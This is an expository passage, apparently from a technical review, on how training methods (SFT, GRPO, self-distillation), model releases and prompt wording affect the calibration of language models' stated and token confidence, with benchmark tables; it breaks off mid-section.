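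The SFT and GRPO models differed in more than their training objective. The SFT models learned to answer immediately, because the datasets contain no reasoning to imitate, while the GRPO models reasoned first. Yaldiz and colleagues also chose the best checkpoint of each run by its test-set results, which inflates the results of both methods.

They then looked for the cause of GRPO's overconfidence. They sampled 64 replies to each training question from the models before training and recorded the probability of the final answer token. This probability exceeded 0.99 in 95% to nearly 100% of replies, depending on the model and dataset, whether the answer was right or wrong. Reinforcement learning can only reward replies that the model produces, so GRPO had hardly any moderately confident replies to reward.

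A second experiment by Yaldiz and colleagues suggests why. They took a question that the model had answered with near certainty and replaced its reasoning with text it had written for another question with a different answer. The model switched to the answer in the borrowed text in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. They conclude that the final token only copies an answer already chosen in the reasoning, so its probability measures how clearly the text points to that answer and is weak evidence of whether the answer is true.

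The experiment supports this conclusion well, but the lack of moderately confident replies can't fully explain GRPO's overconfidence. Even if the model produced such replies, a 0/1 reward would score them no higher than equally accurate replies given with certainty. Yaldiz and colleagues similarly argue in an appendix that if the correct token starts at a well-calibrated probability of 0.7, the reward still pushes it upwards. They didn't test this because all their models were overconfident from the start. Their proposed fix adds a separate loss on the answer token.

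If the final token is uninformative, the variation between reasoning texts may still be informative, and agreement among repeated samples would measure it. But the reward also favours reducing that variation. In the example where 70 of 100 texts lead to A, it favours training until all 100 do.

### Known facts, new facts and the conflict over SFT

Supervised fine-tuning can leave a model poorly calibrated even on labelled task answers. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on five sets of common-sense and reading questions and measured expected calibration errors of 0.095 to 0.205 afterwards. They traced much of the miscalibration to training examples the model could already answer.

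To test this, they sorted the OpenBookQA training questions into known and unknown by whether the model answered them correctly over repeated attempts. They then built six training sets of equal size, from all unknown to all known. ECE rose with the share of known questions, both on OpenBookQA and on two other tests, and even a one-fifth share raised it. The pattern recurred in three other models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on mathematical and medical questions, and when they trained all the weights instead of a small added set.

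During training on known questions, accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, but confidence kept climbing until it averaged above 85% for right and wrong answers alike. With unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together, and confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than it did with known questions (AUROC 0.85 against 0.77). Known examples thus act like repeated passes over a small dataset. The model can lower its loss on them only by becoming more certain, and its confidence also rises on questions that it gets wrong.

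Deleting a quarter of the known examples improved calibration on one dataset and worsened it on another, so removing them is not a reliable remedy. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that fine-tuning on new facts can encourage a model to make things up. Their method, CogCalib, keeps all the examples, identifies the known ones during training by their low loss, and penalizes high confidence only on those. On OpenBookQA, one version lowered ECE from 0.112 to 0.025, while accuracy rose slightly. Applying the same penalty to every example reduced accuracy because it also slowed the learning of new answers.

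Wang and colleagues expect fine-tuning to cause more overconfidence as the training data overlaps more with what models have already learned. If so, fine-tuning a newer model on an old dataset could produce more overconfidence than fine-tuning an older model on the same data. They tested no model larger than 13 billion parameters, so this remains a prediction.

These gains from SFT conflict with the harm from instruction tuning, probably in part because the training data differ. Task fine-tuning trains the model directly on the label whose probability the evaluator later scores. Training on open-ended replies mostly affects wording and format, and it changes the model's probability for any particular fact largely as a side effect.

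The studies also started from different models. The instruction-tuning comparisons began with base models, which were already well calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.062 on MMLU in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' tests. Yaldiz and colleagues and *Know When You're Wrong* both began with released Qwen3 models that were overconfident. *Know When You're Wrong* notes that reinforcement learning was the last stage of their original training. SFT therefore had much more miscalibration to correct, and it reached an ECE of 0.034, roughly that of a good base model, though the tests are not the same. None of these studies trained a base model on labelled answers and an RL-trained model on general chat under the same conditions, so it's unclear how much each difference contributes.

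### Learning from a better-informed teacher

Distillation adds another source of overconfidence, because the teacher may have information that the student lacks. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies on-policy self-distillation, in which the teacher and the student are the same model with different prompts. The student's prompt contains only the question, while the teacher's also includes helpful information, such as a worked solution or feedback on an earlier attempt. Training moves the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's, including those for a confidence statement at the end of the answer.

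Suppose the student can solve half the questions of some type. With the solution in its prompt, the teacher is almost always right and can reasonably state 99% confidence. The student learns to state 99% too, but it doesn't have the solution when it is used, so it is still right only half the time.

Zhang and colleagues set out three parts of the problem. The teacher's chance of success depends on information that isn't in the question, so no rule based on the question alone can reproduce it. Extra information also reduces uncertainty about what to write:

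H(A | X, Z) = H(A | X) − I(A; Z | X).

Here X is the question, Z is the extra information, and A is the reasoning and answer. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and I is how much Z reveals about A once X is known. The student is therefore trained to match probabilities that are sharper than its own knowledge justifies. Developers also choose extra information that helps, so the teacher succeeds more often than the student on average, and the confidence target is too high for the student.

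The usual loss can sharpen the student's probabilities further. It minimizes the KL divergence of the student's probabilities from the teacher's, weighted by the student's own probabilities. If the teacher stays fixed, the loss is lowest when the student matches the geometric mean of the teacher's probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose the teacher gives answer A a probability of 0.99 in 70% of cases and answer B 0.99 in the other 30%, and the student can't tell the cases apart. The ordinary average for A would be about 0.70, which is calibrated. The geometric mean gives odds of 99^(0.7 − 0.3), or about 6.3 to 1, which is a probability of 0.86. If the teacher gives 0.999 instead of 0.99, the student's probability for A rises to 0.94.

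Zhang and colleagues tested two methods. In self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), the teacher sees a demonstration, and in self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), it sees a successful attempt by the student. Their remedy, CaOPD, changes only the confidence target. The student answers each training question several times, a program checks the answers, and the share that are right becomes the target. If three of eight attempts succeed, for example, the target is 0.375. CaOPD writes this figure over the confidence statement in the student's answer and in the teacher's prompt, and training then proceeds as before. The results for Qwen3-8B on science questions were:

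| Training | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 0.897 | +0.587 | 0.587 |
| SDFT | 49.1% | 0.972 | +0.481 | 0.486 |
| SDFT with CaOPD | 50.0% | 0.382 | −0.118 | 0.266 |
| SDPO | 80.6% | 0.935 | +0.129 | 0.157 |
| SDPO with CaOPD | 80.3% | 0.770 | −0.033 | 0.141 |

In Zhang and colleagues' figures, ordinary distillation reduced overconfidence in all eight comparisons, which covered two models, two kinds of task and both methods, although they write that it makes overconfidence worse. Average confidence rose, as the theory predicts, but accuracy rose more. Distillation did sometimes make confidence much worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. When Qwen3-8B learned to use software tools through SDFT, its average stated confidence reached 0.996, and the chance that a right answer got strictly higher confidence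 than a wrong one fell from 0.396 to 0.085. Unlike AUROC, this measure gives no credit for ties, so it falls steeply when nearly every answer gets the same confidence.

CaOPD reduced accuracy little or not at all in these tests, and it lowered ECE in every comparison with ordinary SDFT or SDPO. ECE fell a lot with SDFT but only slightly with SDPO on science questions, where overconfidence was already modest. In some cases CaOPD overcorrected, leaving confidence below accuracy (the negative gaps), perhaps because success rates measured early in training were out of date by the end. On the tool task with SDFT, average confidence came within 0.007 of accuracy but ECE was 0.228, so large errors in opposite directions were cancelling out in the average.

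The correction only partly carried over to new material. After training on the tool task alone, the SDFT model had an ECE of 0.599 on chemistry questions, and CaOPD lowered this to 0.358. The main experiments also rely on a program that can check answers, which many tasks don't have.

### Where in the reasoning confidence is informative

The experiments so far mostly score one confidence value per answer. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, instead compared confidence before, during and after the reasoning. They trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems. The SFT version was trained on correct solutions from a 32-billion-parameter model, the distilled version on that model's token probabilities, and the third version with GRPO.

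Li and colleagues scored how sharply the model's next-token probabilities concentrate on a few tokens. ECE can't be calculated from this score because it isn't a probability of being right. They tested only whether higher scores are associated with success on four sets of competition and school problems.

The distilled model's score before any reasoning was the best predictor of whether it would solve a problem, with an average AUROC of 0.644, compared with 0.594 for the original model and 0.526 after SFT. After GRPO, the average was 0.320, well below chance, so the model's next-token probabilities tended to be sharper on problems it went on to fail. Two of the four sets have only 30 problems each, but distillation also ranked first and GRPO last on the largest set, which has 500.

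A system can save computation by abandoning a reasoning attempt partway through if confidence drops. This worked best for the SFT model on the harder competition problems. When the system kept only 30% of the tokens, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, rose from 18.8% to 26.9%. The GRPO model gained less under limits this tight, because its confidence doesn't separate good attempts from bad ones until the model has settled on an approach.

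The order of the models changed again when confidence was measured after the reasoning. Li and colleagues compared a majority vote over all the sampled answers with a vote among the most confident 10%. The restricted vote raised average accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8% for the GRPO model but lowered it from 59.8% to 54.4% for the SFT model and from 58.5% to 53.5% for the distilled one. Late in the reasoning, the distilled model became more confident in its wrong attempts than in its right ones. An operator who used the restricted vote with the GRPO model would gain 5.4 points over the full vote, but would lose 5.0 points after switching to the distilled model and keeping the same rule.

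The GRPO result is compatible with Yaldiz and colleagues' finding that the final token carries almost no information about correctness. Li and colleagues averaged confidence over the whole reasoning text, which can capture earlier uncertainty that is gone by the time the model writes its answer. When they used only the last 40% of the GRPO model's reasoning, the score became slightly more useful, and a vote among the top 5% reached 63.5%. For the distilled model, they used only the first 60%, before the reversal. This raised the top-10% vote from 53.5% to 55.0%, which was still worse than counting every answer regardless of confidence.

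## How calibration differs from one release to the next

In the experiments on SFT, GRPO and distillation, the researchers knew what had changed between two versions of a model. Customers of a commercial model rarely know this, but they can ask each new release the same questions and compare the results. In most of the comparisons below, the newer release has a lower calibration error, though much of the improvement comes from higher accuracy. A few newer releases have a higher error.

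### Humanity's Last Exam

Scale AI, which created Humanity's Last Exam with the Center for AI Safety, runs a leaderboard that lists each model's accuracy and its RMS calibration error from stated confidence. In the table below, the accuracies and errors for GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro come from Phan and colleagues' August 2025 leaderboard, and the others come from their results as of February 2026. The last two columns are calculated from these. All numbers are percentages.

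| Model | Accuracy | RMS error | Error if always 100% confident | Possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7 | 89 | 97 | 82–92 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3 | 50 | 75 | 50–75 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6 | 49 | 68 | 56–81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6 | 72 | 78 | 73–94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9 | 50 | 54 | 71–96 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) | 34.4 | 46 | 66 | 56–80 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 76 | 69–91 |

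The upper end of each confidence range follows from the RMS error. A root mean square is never smaller than the plain average, so average confidence minus accuracy is at most the RMS error. GPT-4o had an accuracy of 2.7% and an RMS error of 89%, so its average confidence was at most about 92%. The lower end assumes that the model was overconfident in every group of answers. No gap between confidence and accuracy can exceed 1, so squaring a gap never makes it larger, and the average gap must be at least the square of the RMS error. For GPT-4o, that square is 0.89², or 0.79, and adding the accuracy gives an average confidence of at least 82%.

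The ranges for GPT-4o and GPT-5 don't overlap, so on this assumption GPT-5 gave more right answers and also stated lower confidence. The ranges for the two Gemini models overlap almost completely. The error fell by 22 points from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview while accuracy rose by 24, so the extra right answers could explain the whole improvement. Gemini's confidence may also have fallen, but these two figures aren't enough to tell.

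Models with equal errors can also behave differently. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both have an error of 50. If GPT-5 had stated 100% for every answer, its error would have been 75, so its stated confidence must have averaged well below 100%. If Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had done the same, its error would have been 54, only 4 points higher than its actual error.

The older models' calibration errors probably exaggerate how much calibration has improved since. The organizers considered a question only if several leading models of the time had failed it or, on multiple-choice questions, had done no better than chance. This filter selected questions that those models got wrong, and later models weren't used in it, so some of the fall in calibration error would have appeared even if newer models were no better at judging their own answers.

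Mistakes in the answer key have the opposite effect. FutureHouse, a research organization, suggested in 2025 that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and Phan and colleagues partly replicated this. A wrong key makes a confident right answer look overconfident, which hurts the most accurate models most. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) adds that developers optimize their models for leaderboards, so higher scores may partly reflect practice on this kind of question.

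Google has since announced Gemini 4 Argon. Scale Labs, Scale AI's benchmark site, lists the model's accuracy as 53.2% on Humanity's Last Exam (Diamond), a newer version of the test. The site's overview gives no calibration errors for that version, and scores on it aren't directly comparable with the older ones.

### Comparisons that report average confidence

Zhang and colleagues tested 12 commercial and open-weight models on four-option chemistry questions and asked each for a confidence between 0 and 1. They published average confidence alongside accuracy, so readers can see whether a change in ECE came from a change in confidence, accuracy, or both.

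| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 63.3% | 0.608 | −0.025 | 0.106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9% | 0.802 | +0.073 | 0.080 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9% | 0.984 | +0.365 | 0.365 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.9% | 0.997 | +0.278 | 0.278 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.6% | 1.000 | +0.424 | 0.424 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 62.9% | 0.989 | +0.360 | 0.360 |
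| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.4% | 0.874 | +0.150 | 0.155 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.8% | 0.838 | 0.000 | 0.027 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was better calibrated than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its average confidence was slightly higher. Its accuracy was 10 percentage points higher, which accounts for the entire improvement. Both models' stated confidence was close to 100% on almost every question, so it was little help to users in finding the wrong answers.

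Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, average confidence rose by 0.19 but accuracy rose by only 0.10. ECE still fell, because GPT-5.2 was overconfident on some answers and underconfident on others, and these errors nearly cancelled in its average. GPT-5.4's errors were smaller but mostly overconfidence. The fall in ECE may be noise, however. The reported accuracies are all consistent with a test of 210 questions, and at that size an accuracy near 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.03, which is larger than the 0.026 fall in ECE.

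ConfidenceBench, the private 200-question test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, covers longer series. Its questions involve spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, recall of particular words in well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered the whole set three times, and these are the averages:

| Model | Brier score | Accuracy | ECE |
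|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.191 | 67.3% | 0.124 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.149 | 74.5% | 0.141 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 0.069 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.251 | 57.8% | 0.169 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.183 | 70.8% | 0.110 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.145 | 69.0% | 0.096 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 69.4% | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7% | 0.086 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.227 | 60.6% | 0.188 |
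| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | 0.344 |

The Brier score improved with every new Opus and Sonnet release, but not always for the same reason. From Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5, accuracy rose by 7 points while ECE worsened slightly, by little more than its variation between runs. From Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, the Brier score improved by 0.038 even though accuracy fell by almost 2 points. ECE improved only a little, so Sonnet 4.6's confidence probably separated right answers from wrong ones better.

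Within a generation, the larger model had the lower Brier score in every Claude and Gemini pair. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was by far the worst model in the study, behind both models of the previous Gemini generation. Nearly all its stated confidences were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and it was severely overconfident on the spatial and word-recall questions. A newer model therefore isn't necessarily better calibrated, but this result doesn't show that calibration worsened within the Flash-Lite line, because ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested no earlier Flash-Lite model and Gemini 2.5 Flash belongs to a different product line. The ranking also depends on the test. On Zhang and colleagues' chemistry questions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a lower ECE than Gemini 2.5 Flash and about the same ECE as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

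### The same model on easier and harder questions

Claude Opus 4.6 had an ECE of 0.027 on chemistry, about as low as a test of that size can measure, and an RMS calibration error of 46% on Humanity's Last Exam. The difference between the two measures can't account for this contrast. The gap between confidence and accuracy never exceeds 1, so an RMS error of 0.46 implies an ECE of at least 0.46², or 0.21, for the same groups of answers, which is nearly eight times the chemistry figure. On ConfidenceBench, the model was underconfident on all four kinds of question.

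Much of the difference is probably due to how hard the questions are. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered study of 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. Among the sets with no fixed limit on accuracy, the models made the most mistakes on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, and they were overconfident on those puzzles. On easier science and reading questions, all but the smallest model were underconfident. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect.

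Michael and colleagues asked the models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age. The models also stated the chance that the guess would fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, which varied the difficulty without changing the subject. The researchers could calculate the true chances from official US life tables. At the one-year margin, average confidence was 34.2% and the true chance was 9.6%. At the 20-year margin, the easiest, the models tended to be underconfident.

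The simplest explanation is that confidence changes less with question difficulty than accuracy does. A model that always states 80% confidence would be overconfident by 50 points on questions it gets right 30% of the time and by 20 points on those it gets right 60% of the time, but underconfident by 10 points on those it gets right 90% of the time.

A fixed test becomes easier as models improve from one release to the next, so overconfidence on it should shrink even if new models assign confidence in the same way as old ones. Eventually they may become underconfident, and calibration error will rise again. An evaluator can check whether the test getting easier explains a change in calibration by comparing two releases on questions of several difficulty levels, or on questions where their accuracy is about equal.

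The life-expectancy questions allow such a check for two Claude releases from 2025. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored almost the same, 54.5% and 54.0%, but ECE rose from 0.040 to 0.063. The newer model was more underconfident on average, and its overconfidence rose more steeply as the questions got harder.

### From GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Sol

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) compares models over about two years. The test uses three short handwritten answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?", by writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The youngest wrote the most formal answer. The models had to match each text to its writer's age and gender and state their confidence. Random matching would get a third of the texts right on average.

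| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 0.86 | +0.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | 63% | 0.64 | +0.01 |
| DeepSeek V4 (2026) | 23% | 0.88 | +0.65 |

Here the later OpenAI model was more accurate and less confident. It declined to answer in 15 sessions across the study, sometimes on the grounds that nobody can reliably infer age or gender from an anonymous text. GPT-4o never declined.

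The near-zero gap overstates GPT-5.6 Sol's calibration, though. Its average confidence was about right, but its confidence in each answer had no detectable correlation with whether that answer was right (−0.015). A user who trusted only its more confident answers would have been right about as often as one who trusted them all. GPT-4o was worse, because it tended to be more confident when it was wrong (−0.27).

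DeepSeek V4 shows that a recent model can still be severely overconfident on this task. Lee tested no earlier DeepSeek model, so the result doesn't show whether DeepSeek's calibration has changed. The study also uses only three texts, chosen because they defy expectations. Running them through each model dozens of times measures precisely how it handles those texts but provides little evidence about other questions. Lee regards the OpenAI result as consistent with deliberate training for calibration, but it is also consistent with the improvement being a side effect of other changes.

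### Why releases can't isolate a cause

Two releases may differ in size, training data, training methods and default settings at the same time, and developers disclose few of these details. A customer can compare the releases to learn whether to expect different confidence on similar questions, but the comparison shows only the combined effect of these differences, as do the comparisons of base models with released assistants.

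Zhang and colleagues claim more than this evidence supports. They describe a "scaling law of miscalibration", in which greater capability doesn't eliminate overconfidence, and attribute it to on-policy distillation. Their controlled experiments show how distillation can raise confidence in small open models. But among the commercial models they tested, GPT-5.2's average confidence was slightly below its accuracy, and Claude Opus 4.6's matched its accuracy. They also acknowledge that Opus 4.6's training is undisclosed. The table is good evidence that several leading models were overconfident on these chemistry questions, but it doesn't show which training stage caused the overconfidence.

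An outsider can run a controlled experiment on settings that the provider exposes. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested the same underlying GPT-5 model at three levels of reasoning effort, which affects how much the model reasons before answering. The Brier score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high. Accuracy stayed between 74.9% and 76.6%, and ECE between 0.067 and 0.078. Low effort was probably somewhat worse, but the difference between standard and high is well within the variation between runs.

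The smaller GPT-5 Mini (0.131) and GPT-5 Nano (0.133) scored slightly better than the full model at low effort, so a customer who reduces effort to save money may get confidence estimates no more reliable than a smaller model's. Refusals complicate the comparison, because the benchmark counts each one as a random guess with 25% confidence, which is calibrated by construction, and GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of the time. Still, a release that changes the default effort could alter calibration a little even if the weights stay the same.

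### Version names that point to new weights

A model's name doesn't always identify one set of weights. Providers can reassign some names to newer versions, so a customer's program may start using different weights without anyone editing it. A dated name such as o3-mini-2025-01-31 is meant to identify one fixed version. Humanity's Last Exam uses that version of OpenAI's o3-mini to grade answers. If it used a name that could be reassigned, a change in the grader could look like a change in the models being tested.

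Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew wide attention to changes between releases in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). They gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found that accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The study didn't measure calibration, but a drop that large would make a well-calibrated model overconfident on the task unless its confidence fell too.

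Confidence can shift just as much when accuracy improves. If a provider had replaced GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4 without changing the model name that operators see, average confidence on the chemistry questions would have risen from 0.61 to 0.80. A program that accepted every answer with confidence above 0.8 would probably have begun to accept many more answers.

Operators can reduce this risk by requesting a dated version where the provider offers one, and by recording the exact model name and date with every test, as Lee did. A dated name identifies only the model, and consumer chat products may add their own system prompts, safety training or document retrieval. Results from a provider's API may therefore not hold for a chat product built on the same model.

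## How prompt changes alter measured calibration

A dated model name fixes the weights, but an operator can still edit the text around the question. The model may then give different answers, which changes its accuracy, or give the same answers with different confidence. The edit can also change how the evaluator obtains the confidence figure. For example, a new answer format may stop a program from finding the stated percentage.

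A single ECE figure can't separate these effects, which need different repairs. A broken parser needs a software fix, while a real shift in confidence may need a new recalibration map.

### When an edit changes the answers

In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) gave small open models the same questions with five different prompts. They used 500 questions from each of five datasets, three for text classification and two for reasoning. One prompt had a plain instruction, one put the instruction first, one added three worked examples, and one had no explicit instruction. In the fifth, they asked for step-by-step reasoning on the reasoning questions and changed the output format on the classification questions.

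On SST-2, a dataset for classifying film reviews as positive or negative, accuracy varied a lot even among the four prompts that didn't change the output format. The accuracy gap between a model's best and worst prompts was 8 percentage points for Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, and 50 points for the larger Mistral-7B. Across ten instruction-tuned models, size didn't reliably predict this gap on any dataset. If a model's stated confidence stays at 90% when a prompt change lowers its accuracy from 90% to 40%, the model becomes overconfident by 50 points.

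A prompt change sometimes affects only the grading. On ARC-Challenge, a set of four-option science questions, five of the models averaged 79.6% accuracy over the other four prompts but only 14.2% with the step-by-step prompt, below the 25% expected from guessing. The grading program took the first character of each reply as the answer, but the models had begun their reasoning with words such as "The" or "Let". When Karmakar and Chatterjee searched the same replies for phrases such as "Final answer", accuracy rose to 75.5%. When they instead added "Final answer:" to the reasoning and made the model choose a letter, accuracy was 80.8%. With the faulty grades, a calibrated model with an average confidence of 80% would have looked overconfident by about 66 percentage points.

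Stricter grading can also make one confidence signal look better calibrated and another look worse. Kim and Kang first accepted an answer if either it or the reference answer contained the other, and then required an exact match. On three of their datasets, average accuracy fell from 49.3% to 38.7%. Token confidence measured after a bare question had mostly been too low, so the drop brought accuracy closer to it. Stated confidence was already too high, so the drop widened the gap between it and accuracy.

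### The same answer with different confidence

Kim and Kang used answers from a prompt that asked for a short guess and the probability that it was correct. They scored the same answers after different texts, so accuracy was identical in every comparison and any change in calibration error had to come from confidence.

Average token confidence was far higher after this original prompt than after a bare question, yet average ECE was almost the same (0.308 and 0.309). Token confidence was too low in 18 of the 20 model-dataset combinations after the bare question, but too high in all 20 after the original prompt. The average ECE alone does not show this reversal.

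Changing the text before the answer also changed which answers received the higher scores. AUROC was higher after the original prompt in all 20 combinations, averaging 0.757 compared with 0.568.

Kim and Kang then added parts to the prompt one at a time to see which mattered. The answers in each row below are the same, and each follows the label "Guess:".

| Prompt before the answer | Average token confidence | AUROC |
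|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.229 | 0.611 |
| Question and an instruction to give only a short guess | 0.582 | 0.719 |
| Original prompt without the request for a probability | 0.663 | 0.759 |
| Original prompt | 0.732 | 0.757 |

The instruction to answer briefly had the largest effect. Without it, a model may be more likely to start with a full sentence, which would leave less probability for a short answer. The request for a probability raised average token confidence by 0.069 but barely affected the ranking. The size of each effect depends partly on the order in which the instructions are added.

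Smaller edits had less effect. Replacing the label "Answer:" with "Guess:" while keeping the instruction to answer briefly raised average token confidence by only 0.02 and left AUROC almost unchanged.

The difference between the bare question and the original prompt also appeared in four larger models, of up to 72 billion parameters, but it was weaker and less consistent in base models. When a recalibration map fitted on scores from one prompt was applied to scores from the other, its Brier score was 0.05 to 0.15 worse than that of a map fitted on the right prompt. An operator who uses token confidence to decide whether to show an answer should therefore measure that confidence under the prompt that produces the answer.

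Stated confidence can also depend on how an answer is written. Kim and Kang gave the models ready-made answers to trivia questions and asked only for the probability that each was correct. Many questions had several accepted forms of the right answer. The models gave the dataset's main form 0.114 more confidence on average than the first alternative on its list, and 0.074 more than a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. When the right answer was written in that alternative form, the models gave the wrong answer 0.019 more confidence than the right one. An instruction to write names differently could therefore change stated confidence even if the answers meant the same thing.

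### Reading the confidence from the output

Evaluators can calculate different token confidences from the same model output. Suppose a model gives the letter B a probability of 0.20 at the start of a reply, the other permitted letters 0.05 in total, and words such as "The" the remaining 0.75. Its raw confidence in B is 0.20, but if the evaluator counts only the permitted letters, it is 0.20/0.25, or 0.80.

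Karmakar and Chatterjee calculated ECE with both raw and rescaled probabilities for 125 combinations of model, dataset and prompt. The two results differed by 0.149 on average and by more than 0.20 in about a quarter of the combinations. In the most extreme case, Mistral-7B on SST-2 with a changed output format, ECE was 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 with rescaled ones. An evaluator who changes the prompt and the formula together can't tell which one changed the score.

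By comparison, how calibration error was estimated mattered little in Kim and Kang's experiments. They compared ten-group ECE with three methods that don't use fixed groups. Switching methods changed the difference in calibration error between stated and token confidence by at most 0.027 on average.

Measuring stated confidence poses a different problem because a program must first find a number in the reply. After each answer, Karmakar and Chatterjee used the same follow-up to ask for a probability between 0 and 1. With the plain instruction in the original question, their program found a usable number in only 0.2% of Mistral-7B's replies on SST-2. With three of the other prompts, it found one in at least 94%. Across the five datasets, the rate with the plain instruction ranged from 0.2% to 42.4%.

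Replies without a usable number are left out of the calibration score, and the rest may not be typical. Karmakar and Chatterjee therefore excluded any combination in which the program could read fewer than 80% of the replies. They also recommend reporting the percentage of readable replies separately for each prompt, because an average over prompts can hide a near-total failure on one of them.

### Later turns of a conversation

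Karmakar and Chatterjee's test used the same confidence request every time, so the wording of the first question affected how the model replied to that request. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are more confident in answers presented as their own, so a model may state higher confidence when asked about its earlier answer than when the user repeats that answer and asks about it.

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, also used two steps. Their prompt let GPT-5 mini decline a question, and if it did, they asked for its best guess and a confidence. On PopQA, which has many questions about obscure facts, the paper's rates imply that about 20% of these guesses were right. Stated confidence was often between 0.1 and 0.4, with a peak near 0.3, so it was still fairly realistic for questions the model had first declined.

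These experiments cover at most two steps, and Kim and Kang list longer dialogue among the settings they didn't test. In a long conversation, the earlier messages are part of the prompt for each new answer, so they could shift its token confidence just as other prompt changes do. Results from single questions may not hold later in a conversation, so an evaluator should measure calibration at the point where the system will use the confidence.

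### Evidence that confidence is stable

Some tests found that confidence changed very little when the prompt was reworded. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models with ten versions of an instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". For each question, it compared confidence only across versions that had led to equivalent answers. The standard deviation of stated confidence averaged about 0.01 on science questions and 0.02 on PopQA. For a token-based score, the averages were 0.06 and 0.05, respectively.

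All ten instructions asked for a short answer, whereas Kim and Kang got their largest shift by adding or removing that request. The two results are therefore compatible, since switching between near-synonymous instructions may have little effect on confidence even though changing the kind of answer requested can have a large one.

An average over ten wordings can also hide one that behaves differently. If the model's confidence is the same under nine wordings and higher by d under the tenth, the standard deviation is 0.3d. An average standard deviation of 0.02 therefore allows one wording to raise every confidence by about 0.07.

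Confidence can be stable under rewording and still be badly calibrated. A model that always states 95% would be perfectly stable, however often it was wrong. In Xia and colleagues' tests, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.15 on the science questions and 0.61 on PopQA. It also changed little when the models gave answers with different meanings, so it is probably stable partly because it depends only weakly on the answer.

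In *Look It Up*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence on 100 questions and found that the scores were highly consistent when the prompt changed. This evidence is useful because Kim and Kang didn't test commercial models. But whether it rules out a change in calibration depends on how Kale measured consistency.

The correlation between confidence scores before and after a prompt change, a common measure, can miss a change in calibration. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 50 answers 60% confidence, of which 30 are right, and the other 50 answers 80% confidence, of which 40 are right, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. If a new wording raises every confidence by 10 percentage points without changing the answers, the old and new scores have a correlation of exactly 1, but ECE rises to 0.10.

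Correlation also stays at 1 if the new wording moves each confidence halfway towards 100%. The two groups then have confidences of 80% and 90%, and ECE is 0.15. If the model had instead been underconfident by 0.1 throughout, raising every confidence by 0.1 would have removed the error. Calibration can therefore get worse, get better or stay the same when the correlation is 1.

A low correlation doesn't prove that calibration has changed either. If all confidences lie between 0.88 and 0.92, small random changes can reorder them and sharply lower the correlation while barely affecting average confidence and ECE. An evaluator has to compare confidence with correctness under both wordings to find out whether the new one affects calibration.

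### Edits that call for a new check

Changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before a conversation, need a check if they affect how cautious the model should be. Zong and colleagues' prompt announced a payoff of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know". If the chance of being right is p, answering has an expected payoff of

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

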